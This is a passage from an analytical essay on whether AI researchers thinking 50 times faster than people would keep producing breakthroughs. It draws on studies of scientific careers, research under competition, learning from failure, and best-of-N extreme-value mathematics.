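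Work that soon goes out of date can also get a high disruption score. *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging* separates papers that displace earlier research from those that do so without being quickly displaced themselves. As their careers go on, scientists become less likely to write a paper among the 5% most disruptive, but more likely to write one whose effect lasts. A lower average disruption score is therefore hard to treat as a simple loss of quality.

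### What happens when scientists hurry

The effect of haste is easier to see in structural biology, where the quality of results can be scored without relying on citations. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. Each entry records how sharp the experimental data are and how well the proposed structure fits them. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to study what happens when scientists compete to finish first.

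In their model, working longer improves a scientist's result but raises the risk that another team will publish first. Important projects attract more teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work the most. Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure looked in advance by predicting its citations from facts that researchers would already have known, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th.

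Teams finished the more important structures over two months sooner, but their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, that drop would move an average structure to about the 25th percentile. In an interview with Kellogg Insight (2025), Hill called the results of such races "a little sketchier than we might want".

The results changed little when Hill and Stein controlled for how hard each protein was to solve, which might otherwise have explained why quality fell with importance. They also compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins. Only about 20% of the structures from these groups appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of the others, so their scientists had less reason to race. Quality fell less with importance in these groups,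 as it should if competition causes much of the problem. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project sounded to researchers from several fields. Those who thought they had more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause and effect than any of the career comparisons, though it measures what people say they would do. The database shows the same pattern in real structures. Neither measures the hit rate, because the quality scores describe how well someone carried out a project, not how important it was. A rough structure of a crucial protein could still be a breakthrough. Later teams usually recovered most of the lost quality, but they generally had to repeat the experiment used to determine the structure, at a cost of about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill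 and Stein estimate that such repeat work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

A rushed scientist puts less thought into each project, whereas a faster thinker can put in the same amount of thought in less calendar time. Suppose a paper normally takes 500 hours of thought. A scientist who spends only 250 hours on each can write twice as many papers a year. A machine that thinks 50 times faster can do the full 500 hours of thinking in 10 hours, or twice as much thinking in 20. Evidence that rushing harms the quality of research is therefore not evidence that merely thinking faster would harm it.

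A fast researcher might still rush for two reasons. The first is that it may not be able to run enough experiments. If a good paper needs ten training runs and the company has chips for only 100 runs a year, writing 50 papers leaves two runs for each. The thinking behind each paper would be as careful as before, but there would be less evidence. The second reason is competition. If rival companies all have researchers that think 50 times faster, each can be scooped 50 times sooner, at least on problems that need mostly thought. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists cut corners because they risk losing the race, and that risk remains when everyone thinks faster.

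### Scientists who use AI tools

AI tools may already have raised some scientists' output. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, then applied it to 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Researchers who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. That is about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so impact per paper appears to have risen along with output.

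Part of this could come from how adopters are defined. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI. If AI papers were scattered at random, a scientist with 10 papers would have about a 7% chance of writing at least one, and a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. Counting anyone with a single AI paper as an adopter therefore selects prolific scientists, even if AI doesn't help them. AI was also a fashionable subject, which may have attracted citations to papers that used it.

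Hao and colleagues tried to control for selection by comparing scientists with similar early careers. Adopters still had more papers and citations, and the team concluded that AI itself contributed to the advantage. This is reasonable, but matching on early careers can't account for everything that happens later. Ambitious scientists may have been quicker to try AI, and those who already had large datasets had more use for it.

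Most of the tools were very different from an automated researcher. They included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks for analysing images. Such tools can make new kinds of analysis possible as well as speed up old ones, so higher impact per paper may reflect better methods more than greater speed.

The collective results were less favourable. AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, and researchers who built on them engaged with one another's work 22% less. Data availability seemed to be the main reason, since AI papers clustered where data were plentiful. In automated research, each fast researcher may likewise keep a good hit rate by working on the easiest promising problems, while the group as a whole makes fewer distinct discoveries.

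Most of that study covers the time before large language models. Brand found a more recent rise in papers per author on arXiv, but it came mostly from larger teams. Among authors who had posted there before 2020, output was nearly flat once Brand divided the credit for each paper among its co-authors. We can therefore learn little from the rise about what happens to the hit rate when individuals produce more.

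Brand also had AI agents review 4,800 proofs to see whether proofs had become more reliable. Errors were no less common in 2025 than before, and may have become more common. Some were algebra slips that a language model should have caught, which suggests that many authors weren't using AI to check their work. These trends cover everyone who posts papers, so they avoid comparing enthusiastic adopters with other people, but they don't isolate AI's effect on the authors who used it. They mostly describe people using AI as an aid before 2026, not AI systems doing research by themselves.

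Software provides one of the few examples of a tenfold rise in output. Brand cites research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI increased the lines of code that developers wrote more than tenfold, while the number of software releases rose far less. Lines of code are a poor measure of attempts, since a program can be longer without being better. Still, the research shows that an enormous increase in one step of the work can lead to a much smaller increase in finished products, even before counting how many of them are hits.

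### Tenfold and beyond

No group of scientists has ever worked ten times as fast as before. In *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, Fanelli and Larivière (2016) examined more than 40,000 researchers between 1900 and 2013. Early-career scientists now put their names on more papers than they used to, but the study found no sign of a rise after accounting for co-authorship. Even computers, email and online journals did not raise individual output enough to test whether the share of breakthroughs would hold steady.

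The usual definition of a hit, a paper in the top 1%, would also fail if everybody sped up. If every researcher wrote ten times as many papers and all the extra ones were worthless, the hit rate would still be 1%. An AI company could instead use a fixed bar, such as a change that cuts the cost of training a model by at least 5%, and count how many attempts clear it.

A simple formula shows why the human data leave so much open. Suppose that the number of hits grows as output raised to a power $b$:

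$$H = kT^b$$

If $b = 1$, the hit rate is constant. If $b$ is below 1, each increase in output brings proportionally fewer hits.

| Value of $b$ | Hit rate after output doubles | After it rises tenfold | After it rises 50-fold | Increase in hits at 50-fold output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of the original | 100% | 100% | 50 times |
| 0.9 | 93% | 79% | 68% | 34 times |
| 0.8 | 87% | 63% | 46% | 23 times |
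| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 14% | 7 times |

With $b = 0.8$, a scientist whose hit rate is 5% would drop to about 4.4% after doubling their output. That is less than one hit lost per 100 papers, which would be very hard to notice in a single career. At 50 times the output, the same $b$ would yield less than half the hits that a constant rate would. The small trade-off among National Academy members could be the start of a decline like this, or a side effect of busy years unrelated to scale.

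Speed would still be very valuable for producing hits if returns diminished moderately. With $b = 0.8$, a researcher who wrote 50 times as many papers would have 23 times as many hits. A ceiling on the number of hits would reduce the value of speed much more, and the formula doesn't allow for one. Perhaps a researcher has only so many good ideas, and the extra papers repeat them.

Research taste probably also affects whether the hit rate falls. Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas and time for two. If they can tell which ideas are best, they will pursue those first and spend any extra time on worse ones. If they can't tell at all, the twentieth idea they try is as promising as the first, so the hit rate stays the same. Unless the extra thinking time also brings better ideas, greater speed should therefore lower a great researcher's hit rate more than a middling one's, which would be lower to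 begin with.

If output rises tenfold and each project still gets as much thought and as many experiments as before, a reasonable guess seems to be that the share of breakthroughs will be between 60% and 100% of its original level. This guess extrapolates from a pattern seen in roughly twofold changes in output. For a 50-fold rise, the same pattern gives a wider range, and even the bottom of that range could be too high if there is a ceiling that no human career has reached.

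## Does a researcher go on producing breakthroughs if given more working time?

At 50 times human speed, a machine would do about a dozen careers' worth of thinking in ten calendar years, so it matters whether people keep producing breakthroughs late in their careers. If each paper has the same chance of being a breakthrough, no matter how many came before it, the machine can keep producing breakthroughs for as long as it works. If people start with a limited stock of good ideas, the machine may only run out of its own sooner.

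### The steady lottery

*A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* describes a very simple version of the lottery. The chance that someone produces a particular kind of result, such as a scientific paper or a goal in a football match, during a fixed stretch of time $t$ is

$$p_t = \varphi L_t$$

where $\varphi$ is a small constant for the field and $L_t$ is the person's current ability. The chance doesn't depend on how long the person has worked or how much they have already produced. A researcher with a 10% chance of a breakthrough in each year of thought would still have it in year 500, provided that their ability held up.

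The main evidence for steady odds is the random-impact rule, which holds that each of a scientist's papers is equally likely to be their most cited. Most of the physicists that Sinatra and colleagues studied published their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first, but this is consistent with the rule because the number of papers scientists write also changes over a career. Someone who writes 30 papers in the first 20 years and 10 afterwards has a 75% chance of writing their most-cited one in the first 20 years, even if their ability never declines.

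To control for changes in output over a career, Sinatra and colleagues kept the dates of each physicist's papers fixed and randomly reassigned the citation counts among them. If physicists had become less able with age, their best papers would have come earlier in the real careers than in the shuffled ones, and if experience had helped, they would have come later. The timing in the real and shuffled careers was indistinguishable. A physicist's most-cited paper was as likely to be their first as their last. The same was true across disciplines, decades, and career lengths.

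Careers can look very different under this rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Dashun Wang, one of the researchers, said in Kellogg Insight's *Why a Scientist's Big Break May Be Just Around the Corner* (2016) that he sometimes calls the study "the hope project", because scientists who keep publishing keep drawing from the same distribution.

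The sample of 2,887 physicists is large enough to rule out a steep decline. By a rough calculation, a steady fall of a fifth in the chance of writing one's best paper, between the first paper and the last, would have been visible, but a fall of a tenth might not have been. The smaller fall would make little difference within one lifetime. But if it were repeated with every 40 years of work, a researcher thinking 50 times faster would be down to about a quarter of its original hit rate after ten calendar years, or 500 years of work.

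Steady odds could also result from two trends that cancel out. Perhaps people gain from experience and lose about as much from ageing. A machine that gained experience without ageing would then improve over time.

However, the kind of experience may matter as well as the amount. Simonton (2000), in *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise*, compared the success of 911 operas with their 59 composers' experience at the time. He found signs of "overtraining", in which too much practice at one narrow kind of work does harm, and of "cross-training", in which practice at related kinds helps. A fast researcher with centuries of working time would probably do better to vary its work.

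### Exceptions to the rule

American professors don't follow the random-impact rule. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked 12,611 of them from five years before they received tenure to five years after. Tenure is a permanent post that universities grant or refuse after a trial period. Papers in the top 5% by citations for their year and subfield made up a larger share of the professors' work before tenure than after it, and the professors' most-cited papers from those 11 years also tended to come before tenure. In the groups the team examined outside the tenure track, researchers' best papers did fall at random.

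Running out of ideas is a poor explanation for this. The professors' output rose until about the year before tenure and then levelled off or fell, whether tenure came 6 or 14 years after the doctorate. The change therefore coincided with tenure rather than with a particular career length. After tenure, about two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic, and their work became more novel and riskier. The lower hit rate could therefore reflect weaker incentives, bolder choices, or both. This suggests that the odds of a hit stay steady only while researchers have the same reasons to choose the same sorts of project. An AI company might be able to arrange that.

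Nobel laureates seem to be another exception, but mostly because of how the prizes are awarded. *Scientific elite revisited* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the careers of 545 of the 590 people who won science Nobels between 1900 and 2016, and found that their prize-winning papers tended to come early. The committees don't give prizes to the dead, so a scientist who makes a great discovery at 30 is more likely to live to collect the prize than one who makes it at 70. When Li, Yin and colleagues removed the prize-winning papers, each laureate's three most-cited remaining papers were equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of that laureate's papers.

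The rule also fails when researchers measure disruption instead of citations. Li, Livan and Righi (2023), in *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers*, ran the same kind of shuffling test on long careers in computer science and physics, and found that the most disruptive papers came earlier than in the shuffled careers. Yet scientists who peaked late tended to have higher peaks, after adjusting for the general decline in disruption over the years and several other factors. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) disputes the measure itself, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these results. But if disruption is closer than citations to what we mean by a breakthrough, the odds of producing one do get worse with time.

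### A stock that runs down

Even if the random-impact rule held perfectly, it would not show that more time brings more breakthroughs without limit. Under the rule, each piece of work has the same chance of being a breakthrough, but a researcher may be able to produce only so many. Simonton's 1997 career model combines equal odds with a limited supply of potential work.

According to Hambrick, the model starts from the number of combinations of ideas that a person is capable of forming. Only some of these are workable, and Simonton calls that number the person's initial creative potential, $m$. At any point in a career, the potential divides into ideas the person hasn't had yet ($x$), rough ideas waiting in notebooks ($y$), and finished works ($z$):

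$$m = x + y + z$$

Each year, the person turns a fixed share $a$ of the unused stock into rough ideas, and a fixed share $b$ of the rough ideas into finished works. In symbols,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -ax, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = ax - by, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = by$$

Solving these gives the number of works finished per year, $t$ years into the career. The solution appears in Xie (2019), in *Predicting publication productivity for researchers*, as

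$$p(t) = c\left(e^{-at} - e^{-bt}\right), \qquad c = \frac{abm}{b-a}$$

Simonton called $a$ the ideation rate and $b$ the elaboration rate. Both rates depend on the field, so they are probably higher for a poet than for a novelist. The potential $m$ depends on the person and sets the height of the curve. The constant $c$ is calculated from the other three.

Simonton's own example uses $a = 0.04$, $b = 0.05$ and $c = 61$, which makes $m$ equal to 305. Output starts near zero because no ideas are ready to be developed yet. It peaks at about five works a year after 22 years and falls to half that after 60, which would be ages 42 and 80 for someone who starts at 20. This agrees with the averages for real creative careers in Simonton's *Does Creativity Decline with Age?* Someone who retires after 40 years has finished about 162 works, leaving nearly half of the stock of 305 unused.

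Suppose we multiply both rates by 50 and leave the stock alone. Then $a = 2$, $b = 2.5$, and the curve becomes

$$p(t) = 3050\left(e^{-2t} - e^{-2.5t}\right)$$

The output curve has the same shape, but everything happens 50 times sooner. Output peaks after a little over five months, at a rate of 250 works a year. The table compares this researcher with one who has steady odds of a hit and an unlimited supply of ideas. Both finish the same number of works in the first year, and 5% of their works are hits.

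| Calendar year | Works, unlimited supply | Hits | Works, stock not refilled | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 10 | 199 | 10 |
| 2 | 199 | 10 | 87 | 4 |
| 3 | 199 | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| 4 | 199 | 10 | 3 | 0.1 |

After ten years, the researcher with an unlimited supply has about 100 hits, and the one with a fixed stock has 15. Working faster cannot raise that total of 15, which is less than double what the same researcher would achieve in an ordinary 40-year career. A person with twice the creative potential would finish about 324 works in 40 years at human speed, more than the fast researcher with a fixed stock could ever produce. If Simonton's model is right and nothing refills the stock, speed alone would be a very poor substitute for greater creative potential.

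### Is there really a stock?

The fit between the curve and average careers is weak evidence for a stock of ideas, because many other things could make output rise and then fall. For example, scientists gather students and funding in their thirties, then take on committee work. Hambrick notes that researchers can only estimate a person's potential after watching part of their career. This makes it hard to test whether someone has used up their ideas separately from whether they have stopped publishing.

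The curve also fits some groups badly. Xie tested it on computer scientists in DBLP, a large database of the field's publications, and it didn't reproduce their average output between 2001 and 2018. This may not count against Simonton's theory, since more than 99.5% of the people in the data had written 40 papers or fewer. Many were probably students who left research after graduating, and Xie thinks the curve may still fit productive scientists with long careers.

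But some productive scientists with long careers don't show the decline. Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*, studied 13,680 university professors in Quebec. Output rose sharply from age 28 to 40 and more slowly up to 50. The most active professors then kept publishing at the same rate until they retired, and researchers over 55 were still writing high-impact papers. Older professors often have larger laboratories, so some of the later ideas may have come from their students.

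*Probing the Mind Behind the (Literal and Figurative) Lightbulb* (2014) raises a deeper objection, criticising Simonton for treating ideas as separate, countable things. Suppose a person takes 100 steps of thought to reach an idea, then one more step to apply it in each of two ways. A third result takes 101 completely different steps. A count would give three results, although the first two share nearly all of their thinking. If new ideas grow out of old ones in this way, it makes little sense to say that a person had a fixed number of them from the start.

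Arithmetic supports the objection. If ideas are combinations of concepts, someone who knows 100 concepts can form 4,950 pairs, and someone who knows 200 can form 19,900. Most pairs will be useless, but a researcher that keeps learning could easily add possibilities faster than it uses them up. The researcher therefore seems unlikely to run out of ideas altogether, though it may still run out of good ideas that it is inclined to look for.

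### Hot streaks

A scientist's best papers tend to come close together. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* examined 20,040 scientists and found that their two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to come one after the other as chance would predict. In the model the paper fits to these careers, the impact of a scientist's work rises above its usual level for a while and then returns to about where it was.

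About 90% of the scientists had at least one such streak. Streaks most often lasted about 3.7 years and typically took up a fifth of the career. They were equally likely to begin at any point in a scientist's sequence of papers, which explains how the random-impact rule can hold even though hits cluster. Scientists published better papers during a streak but not more of them, so a burst of extra attempts isn't the cause.

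A fast researcher would get through a 3.7-year streak in 27 days. Whether it would then go on producing breakthroughs depends on whether streaks keep coming. Of the scientists who had any streak, 68% had only one, and very few had more than two. If streaks began at a constant random rate, and that rate left 10% of scientists without one, about three-quarters of the others should have had two or more, but only 32% did. It looks more as if most scientists find one especially productive line of work and then exhaust it.

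That would limit the value of faster thinking, but the method may exaggerate the pattern. Every career has some best stretch, and the model may count ordinary luck as a streak, making streaks seem almost universal. The results for Nobel laureates are more encouraging. They had 1.93 streaks on average, lasting about 5.2 years, and produced 88% of their prize-winning work during them. At least some researchers can therefore have a second streak, though they are much more capable than a middling researcher.

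Later work suggests how streaks begin. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, sorted each scientist's papers into topics and measured how widely the person's attention was spread:

$$H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of papers on topic $i$ and $n$ is the number of papers. $H$ is 0 if all ten papers from some period are on one topic, and 1 if each is on a different topic. Scientists worked on a wider range of topics than usual before a hot streak, and a narrower range than usual once it began. Artists and film directors showed the same pattern.

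Scientists who explored and then focused were 19.2% more likely than usual to start a streak at that point, while those who did only one of the two were less likely than usual. The increase is modest, and the causation could partly run the other way, since scientists naturally drop other topics to pursue an exciting discovery.

If exploring first does help, a fast researcher has an advantage, because it can explore for decades of its own time and repeat the cycle many times. But it also has to recognise which explored topic deserves the next few years. The scientists usually didn't choose the most recent topic, the most popular one, or the one that had brought them the most citations. Liu and colleagues could predict the choice with 89% accuracy from features of the topics and teams, so a machine might learn to imitate such choices, but that is easier than knowing which ones are good.

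### Learning from failure

Most attempts at a hard problem fail, so a researcher's long-term prospects depend on whether it learns from its failures. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, studied 776,721 research grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, along with the records of start-up founders and terrorist organisations. The last failure before a success was better than the first, on measures such as reviewers' scores for a grant application, which would not be the case if success were purely luck. But long runs of failure were more common than they would be if everyone learned steadily.

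To explain both facts, Yin and colleagues proposed a model in which every attempt has many parts. A grant application, for example, has a budget, a research plan and some preliminary data. Each part has a score between 0 and 1. When preparing the next attempt, the applicant either reuses the best version of a part from the last $k$ attempts or makes a new version with a random score. The chance of making a new one is

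$$p = (1 - x^*)^{\alpha}$$

where $x^*$ is the score of the best remembered version. A high $\alpha$ means that the applicant leaves good work alone. With $\alpha = 1$, they redo a part that scores 0.9 one time in ten. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they redo it nearly one time in three.

In the model, the effect of memory on progress has a sharp threshold at $k^* = 1/\alpha$ past attempts. For a researcher with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is two attempts. If they look back at only one, they keep losing good versions, and the quality of their attempts stops rising after a small early improvement. If they look back at three, they keep improving, and in the long run they do so as fast as someone who remembers every failure. They also need less and less time for each attempt, because they can reuse more of their work.

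The records are consistent with this account. Many people never succeeded, despite making about as many attempts as those who did. Among people who failed many times, those who eventually succeeded had started out no better than those who never did. But the gaps between attempts shrank only for those who eventually succeeded, and this difference appeared early in the run of failures. They also improved between their first and second attempts, though the evidence for this was weak in the grant data.

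Below the threshold, speed helps very little. A researcher who thinks 50 times faster makes 50 times as many attempts, all of about the same quality. One might succeed by luck, but the thousandth attempt has no better chance than the tenth. Above the threshold, later attempts are better than earlier ones, so speed helps more than it would if every attempt had the same chance of success.

A machine could keep a perfect record of its failures and still fall below the threshold. In the model, the applicant knows how good each part was. But when a new way of training an AI model fails, the researcher sees one disappointing result and has to work out which of many decisions caused it. If it blames the wrong ones, it will throw away good parts and keep bad ones, however much it remembers. Drawing the right conclusions from a failed experiment is part of research taste, and a middling researcher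 would by definition be only middling at it.

These results are compatible with the stability of the Q parameter over a career. Grant applicants try repeatedly to reach one known goal and receive reviews each time, whereas $Q$ covers everything a scientist publishes, on whatever problems they choose. People can get better at a particular task without getting better at choosing the next one. Speed should therefore be more useful for a well-defined problem with clear feedback than for finding new directions in a field.

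### Age and the growing burden of knowledge

In his article for *Scientific American*, Simonton points out that career decline depends more on how long people have been in their careers than on how old they are, so he doubts that brain aging, the popular explanation, is the main cause. People who start late also peak late, sometimes in their sixties or seventies, when those who started early are past their best. The timing also differs between fields. Mathematicians and lyric poets tend to peak early and then decline fairly fast, while historians and philosophers peak later and may hardly decline at all.

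Simonton presents this as good news for older people, but it is less encouraging for automated research. A machine would escape a decline caused by ageing brains, but if the cause is something about spending decades in the same career, a machine fast enough to fit those decades into a calendar year might decline within that year.

Another part of the explanation is that people must learn more and more before they can contribute, which economists call the burden of knowledge. *The Innovation Paradox* (2023) cites Benjamin Jones's finding that inventors have been making their first invention at older ages. In an earlier working paper, Jones found that innovators are productive for a shrinking part of their lives. The loss to society is greatest if their raw ability peaks when they are young. Institutions may add to the delay. Gingras and colleagues report that the average age at which American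 researchers received their first grant from the National Institutes of Health rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004.

The burden of knowledge favours fast machines because they can study faster and because developers can copy a trained system instead of teaching each new researcher from scratch. A human field loses a lifetime of learning each time an expert dies. Human careers probably understate how much a long-lived mind could do, because people spend so much of their time preparing that they have little left for research.

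### Which causes of decline would affect a machine

Death, illness and failing memory would not limit an AI system as they limit people, and administrative duties would not limit it unless its owners assigned it some. Li, Livan and Righi mention three possible reasons why younger scientists tend to be more innovative: innovative people leave academia, tenure weakens the incentive to innovate, and cognitive abilities decline. These need not apply to an AI system. To the extent that they explain why younger scientists are more innovative, we should expect an AI system to keep up its early rate of discovery for longer than a person does.

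A fixed outlook is more likely to carry over to machines. According to The Jerusalem Post, the computational social scientist Raiyan Abdul Baten suggests that researchers tend to keep citing papers from about two years before their own first publication. If so, they may spend their careers improving on the ideas that were current when they were students. A machine also acquires many of its assumptions at one time, during training. It could then spend decades of its own time working from those assumptions, with few new outside papers to challenge them.

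People can partly escape their old outlook by changing subject. Nobel laureates' papers from the year after the prize had 11.1% less impact on average than those from the year before, and laureates were much more likely than expected to take up a topic that was new to them. Their impact recovered within four years. Li, Yin and colleagues warn that the change of topic may not have caused the drop. If it did, the drop was small, and a machine thinking 50 times faster would recover from it in about a month. Its developers could also retrain it on different material, but then the gain would not come from speed alone.

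The remaining cause is a shortage of good ideas. Even if a researcher never runs out of ideas, a field can run out of easy problems, and a fast researcher would use these up sooner. *The Innovation Paradox* cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which found that research effort yields less than it used to in semiconductors, crops and health. Human scientists who exhaust one problem can usually wait for someone else's discovery to open up another, but a machine that works through 50 years of problems in less than a year may have to wait a long time for such a discovery.

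Simonton's model can show how much this matters if we let new material flow into the stock. Suppose that enough arrives for $r$ more works each year:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r - ax$$

Once the original stock is gone, the researcher finishes exactly $r$ works a year, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Thinking faster only shortens the time an idea spends waiting. If new material comes from other people's papers and slow experiments, and there is enough for four works a year, a researcher thinking 50 times faster still finishes four a year. If the material comes from the researcher's own earlier results, as it often does in mathematics, the supply also grows 50 times faster, and the researcher finishes 200 works a year. We can't learn from human careers how much material comes from each source, because a person's own ideas and everyone else's arrive at the same human pace.

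## How fast does the best result improve with the number of attempts?

If a fast researcher's thousandth attempt is as promising as its first, its number of successes rises in proportion to its speed, but its best result improves much more slowly. For example, imagine a runner whose fitness never changes and whose times vary only by luck. The runner will set a personal record about five times in 100 races, counting the first race, and only about nine times in 5,000.

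This is because the latest of $I$ races is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so its chance of being the best yet is $1/I$. The expected number of records is therefore

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{I} \approx \ln I + 0.58$$

The economist Samuel Kortum uses this result in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), and it holds whatever the distribution of outcomes. A researcher who makes 5,000 attempts instead of 100 can expect about four more records. How much those four records improve the best outcome depends on the shape of the distribution.

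### Thin and heavy tails

The table shows how many times better a researcher's typical best result becomes as the number of independent attempts increases from 100.

| Distribution of results | 10 times the attempts | 50 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (average 100, standard deviation 20) | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Log-normal (variance of the logarithm 0.93) | 2.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Power law ($\alpha = 2$) | 3.2 | 7.1 | 32 |

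If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ attempts is $\mu + \sigma E(N)$, where $E(N)$ is the expected number of standard deviations by which the best attempt beats the mean. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses this formula to forecast the gains from asking a language model the same question repeatedly. $E(N)$ is about 2.5 for 100 attempts, 3.2 for 1,000, 3.7 for 5,000 and 4.4 for 100,000. In the table's example, the best of 100 attempts scores about 150 and the best of 5,000 only 174.

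In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the result follows a normal distribution. Each extra standard deviation therefore multiplies the result instead of adding to it, and the typical best is

$$e^{\mu + \sigma E(N)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ now describe the logarithm. This grows faster than the normal case, but each further tenfold increase in attempts helps less. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 doubles the best result, while going from 100,000 to a million multiplies it by about 1.6.

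If results follow a power law with tail exponent $\alpha$, the best of $N$ attempts grows as $N^{1/\alpha}$, so every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the best result by the same factor. With $\alpha = 1$, 50 times as many attempts would give a best result 50 times as large.

Some results, such as how efficiently a program uses a chip, also have a ceiling, so extra attempts can only close the remaining gap. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains that the largest values from most distributions behave in one of three ways, depending on whether the tail is thin, heavy or bounded. The log-normal counts as thin-tailed in this scheme, but over the range that matters here it is closer to a power law than to a normal distribution.

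### How much speed makes up for a lower Q

In the Q-model, each scientist's citations follow a log-normal distribution, and a higher $Q$ raises all of them by the same factor. Sinatra and colleagues estimated that the logarithm of the luck factor has a mean of 0.92 and a variance of 0.93. The exchange rates between speed and ability below are a new calculation from that fit, not figures they published.

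Starting from 100 papers, writing ten times as many roughly doubles the citations of anyone's best paper, and writing 50 times as many roughly triples them. A scientist with a $Q$ of 10 has an advantage of 8.3 over one with a $Q$ of 1.2. To match the best of the abler scientist's 100 papers, the other needs $N$ papers, where

$$E(N) = E(100) + \frac{\ln(10/1.2)}{\sqrt{0.93}} \approx 2.51 + 2.20 = 4.71$$

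This makes $N$ about 460,000, or 4,600 times the more able scientist's 100 papers. At two papers a year, the more able scientist would take 50 years to write those 100. The other scientist, writing 50 times as fast, would take 4,600 years to write 460,000.

Those two scientists are extreme cases. A middling physicist, with a $Q$ of 2.5, would need about 150 times as many papers to match the best paper of someone with a $Q$ of 10. If the middling physicist wrote 50 times as many, their best paper would get about three-quarters as many citations as the best paper of the scientist with a $Q$ of 10. This would match the best paper of someone in the top 1% of the sample who worked at normal speed. So in this model, speed can make up for most of the gap between a middling physicist and a great one.

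Speed is a much weaker substitute for better thinking if luck matters less. In the physics fit, luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between papers, and a middling researcher would need about 40 times as many papers to match someone at the top 1%. Janosov and colleagues found that luck's share was 52% in theoretical computer science. With that share, matching someone at the top 1% would take nearly 6,000 times as many papers, and a middling researcher working 50 times faster would match only someone at about the top 11%. The case for speed therefore depends heavily on luck's share in AI research.

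### Modest results and rare ones

The same gap looks different when measured by the number of papers above a fixed bar. The table shows the chance that any one paper passes the bar, again based on the physics fit.

| Citations after ten years | $Q = 10$ | $Q = 2.5$ | $Q = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 | 43% | 5.2% | 0.86% |
| More than 100 | 7.6% | 0.20% | 0.014% |
| More than 250 | 0.86% | 0.0066% | 0.00023% |

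A paper by the scientist with a $Q$ of 10 is 50 times as likely to reach 30 citations as a paper by the scientist with a $Q$ of 1.2, and about 3,700 times as likely to reach 250. If the lower-$Q$ scientist worked 50 times faster, they would produce as many papers with at least 30 citations as the higher-$Q$ scientist, but only one paper with at least 250 for every 75 by the higher-$Q$ scientist.

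A middling scientist would do better. With a 50-fold speedup, they would produce six times as many papers with more than 30 citations as the scientist with a $Q$ of 10, and about a third more with over 100. The two would produce equal numbers of papers with more than about 125 citations, but the fast scientist would produce only about 40% as many with more than 250.

This widening gap comes from the log-normal shape. Under a power law, the ratio between two scientists' hit rates would be the same at every bar:

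$$\left(\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, a scientist with four times the $Q$ would have 16 times the hit rate, so someone 50 times faster would produce more hits even at the highest bars. With $\alpha = 3$, the ratio would be 64, so the faster scientist would produce slightly fewer hits at every bar.

The physics data can't show which distribution is right for the rarest papers. The sample contains roughly 100,000 papers, judging by the fitted output per scientist, which is too few to test a predicted rate of about two in a million. The figure of 3,700 is therefore an extrapolation, and it would be much smaller if the tail were heavier than the log-normal's.

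### Economists' models of research as search

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain why economies keep growing. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) set out to explain why American patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of researchers rose sixfold.

In his 1994 working paper, each researcher has ideas at a steady rate, and the quality of each idea is a random draw from a distribution that never changes. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The chance of a record falls as $1/I$, so the number of patents each year depends on current research divided by all earlier research. Research therefore has to grow exponentially to keep the number of patents per year constant.

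Kortum then proves that a constant flow of patents produces steady productivity growth only if the quality of ideas follows a power law. Under any other distribution, the average percentage improvement from a new record changes as the records get higher. With a power law, productivity is proportional to

$$(\text{total past research})^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = 1/\alpha$$

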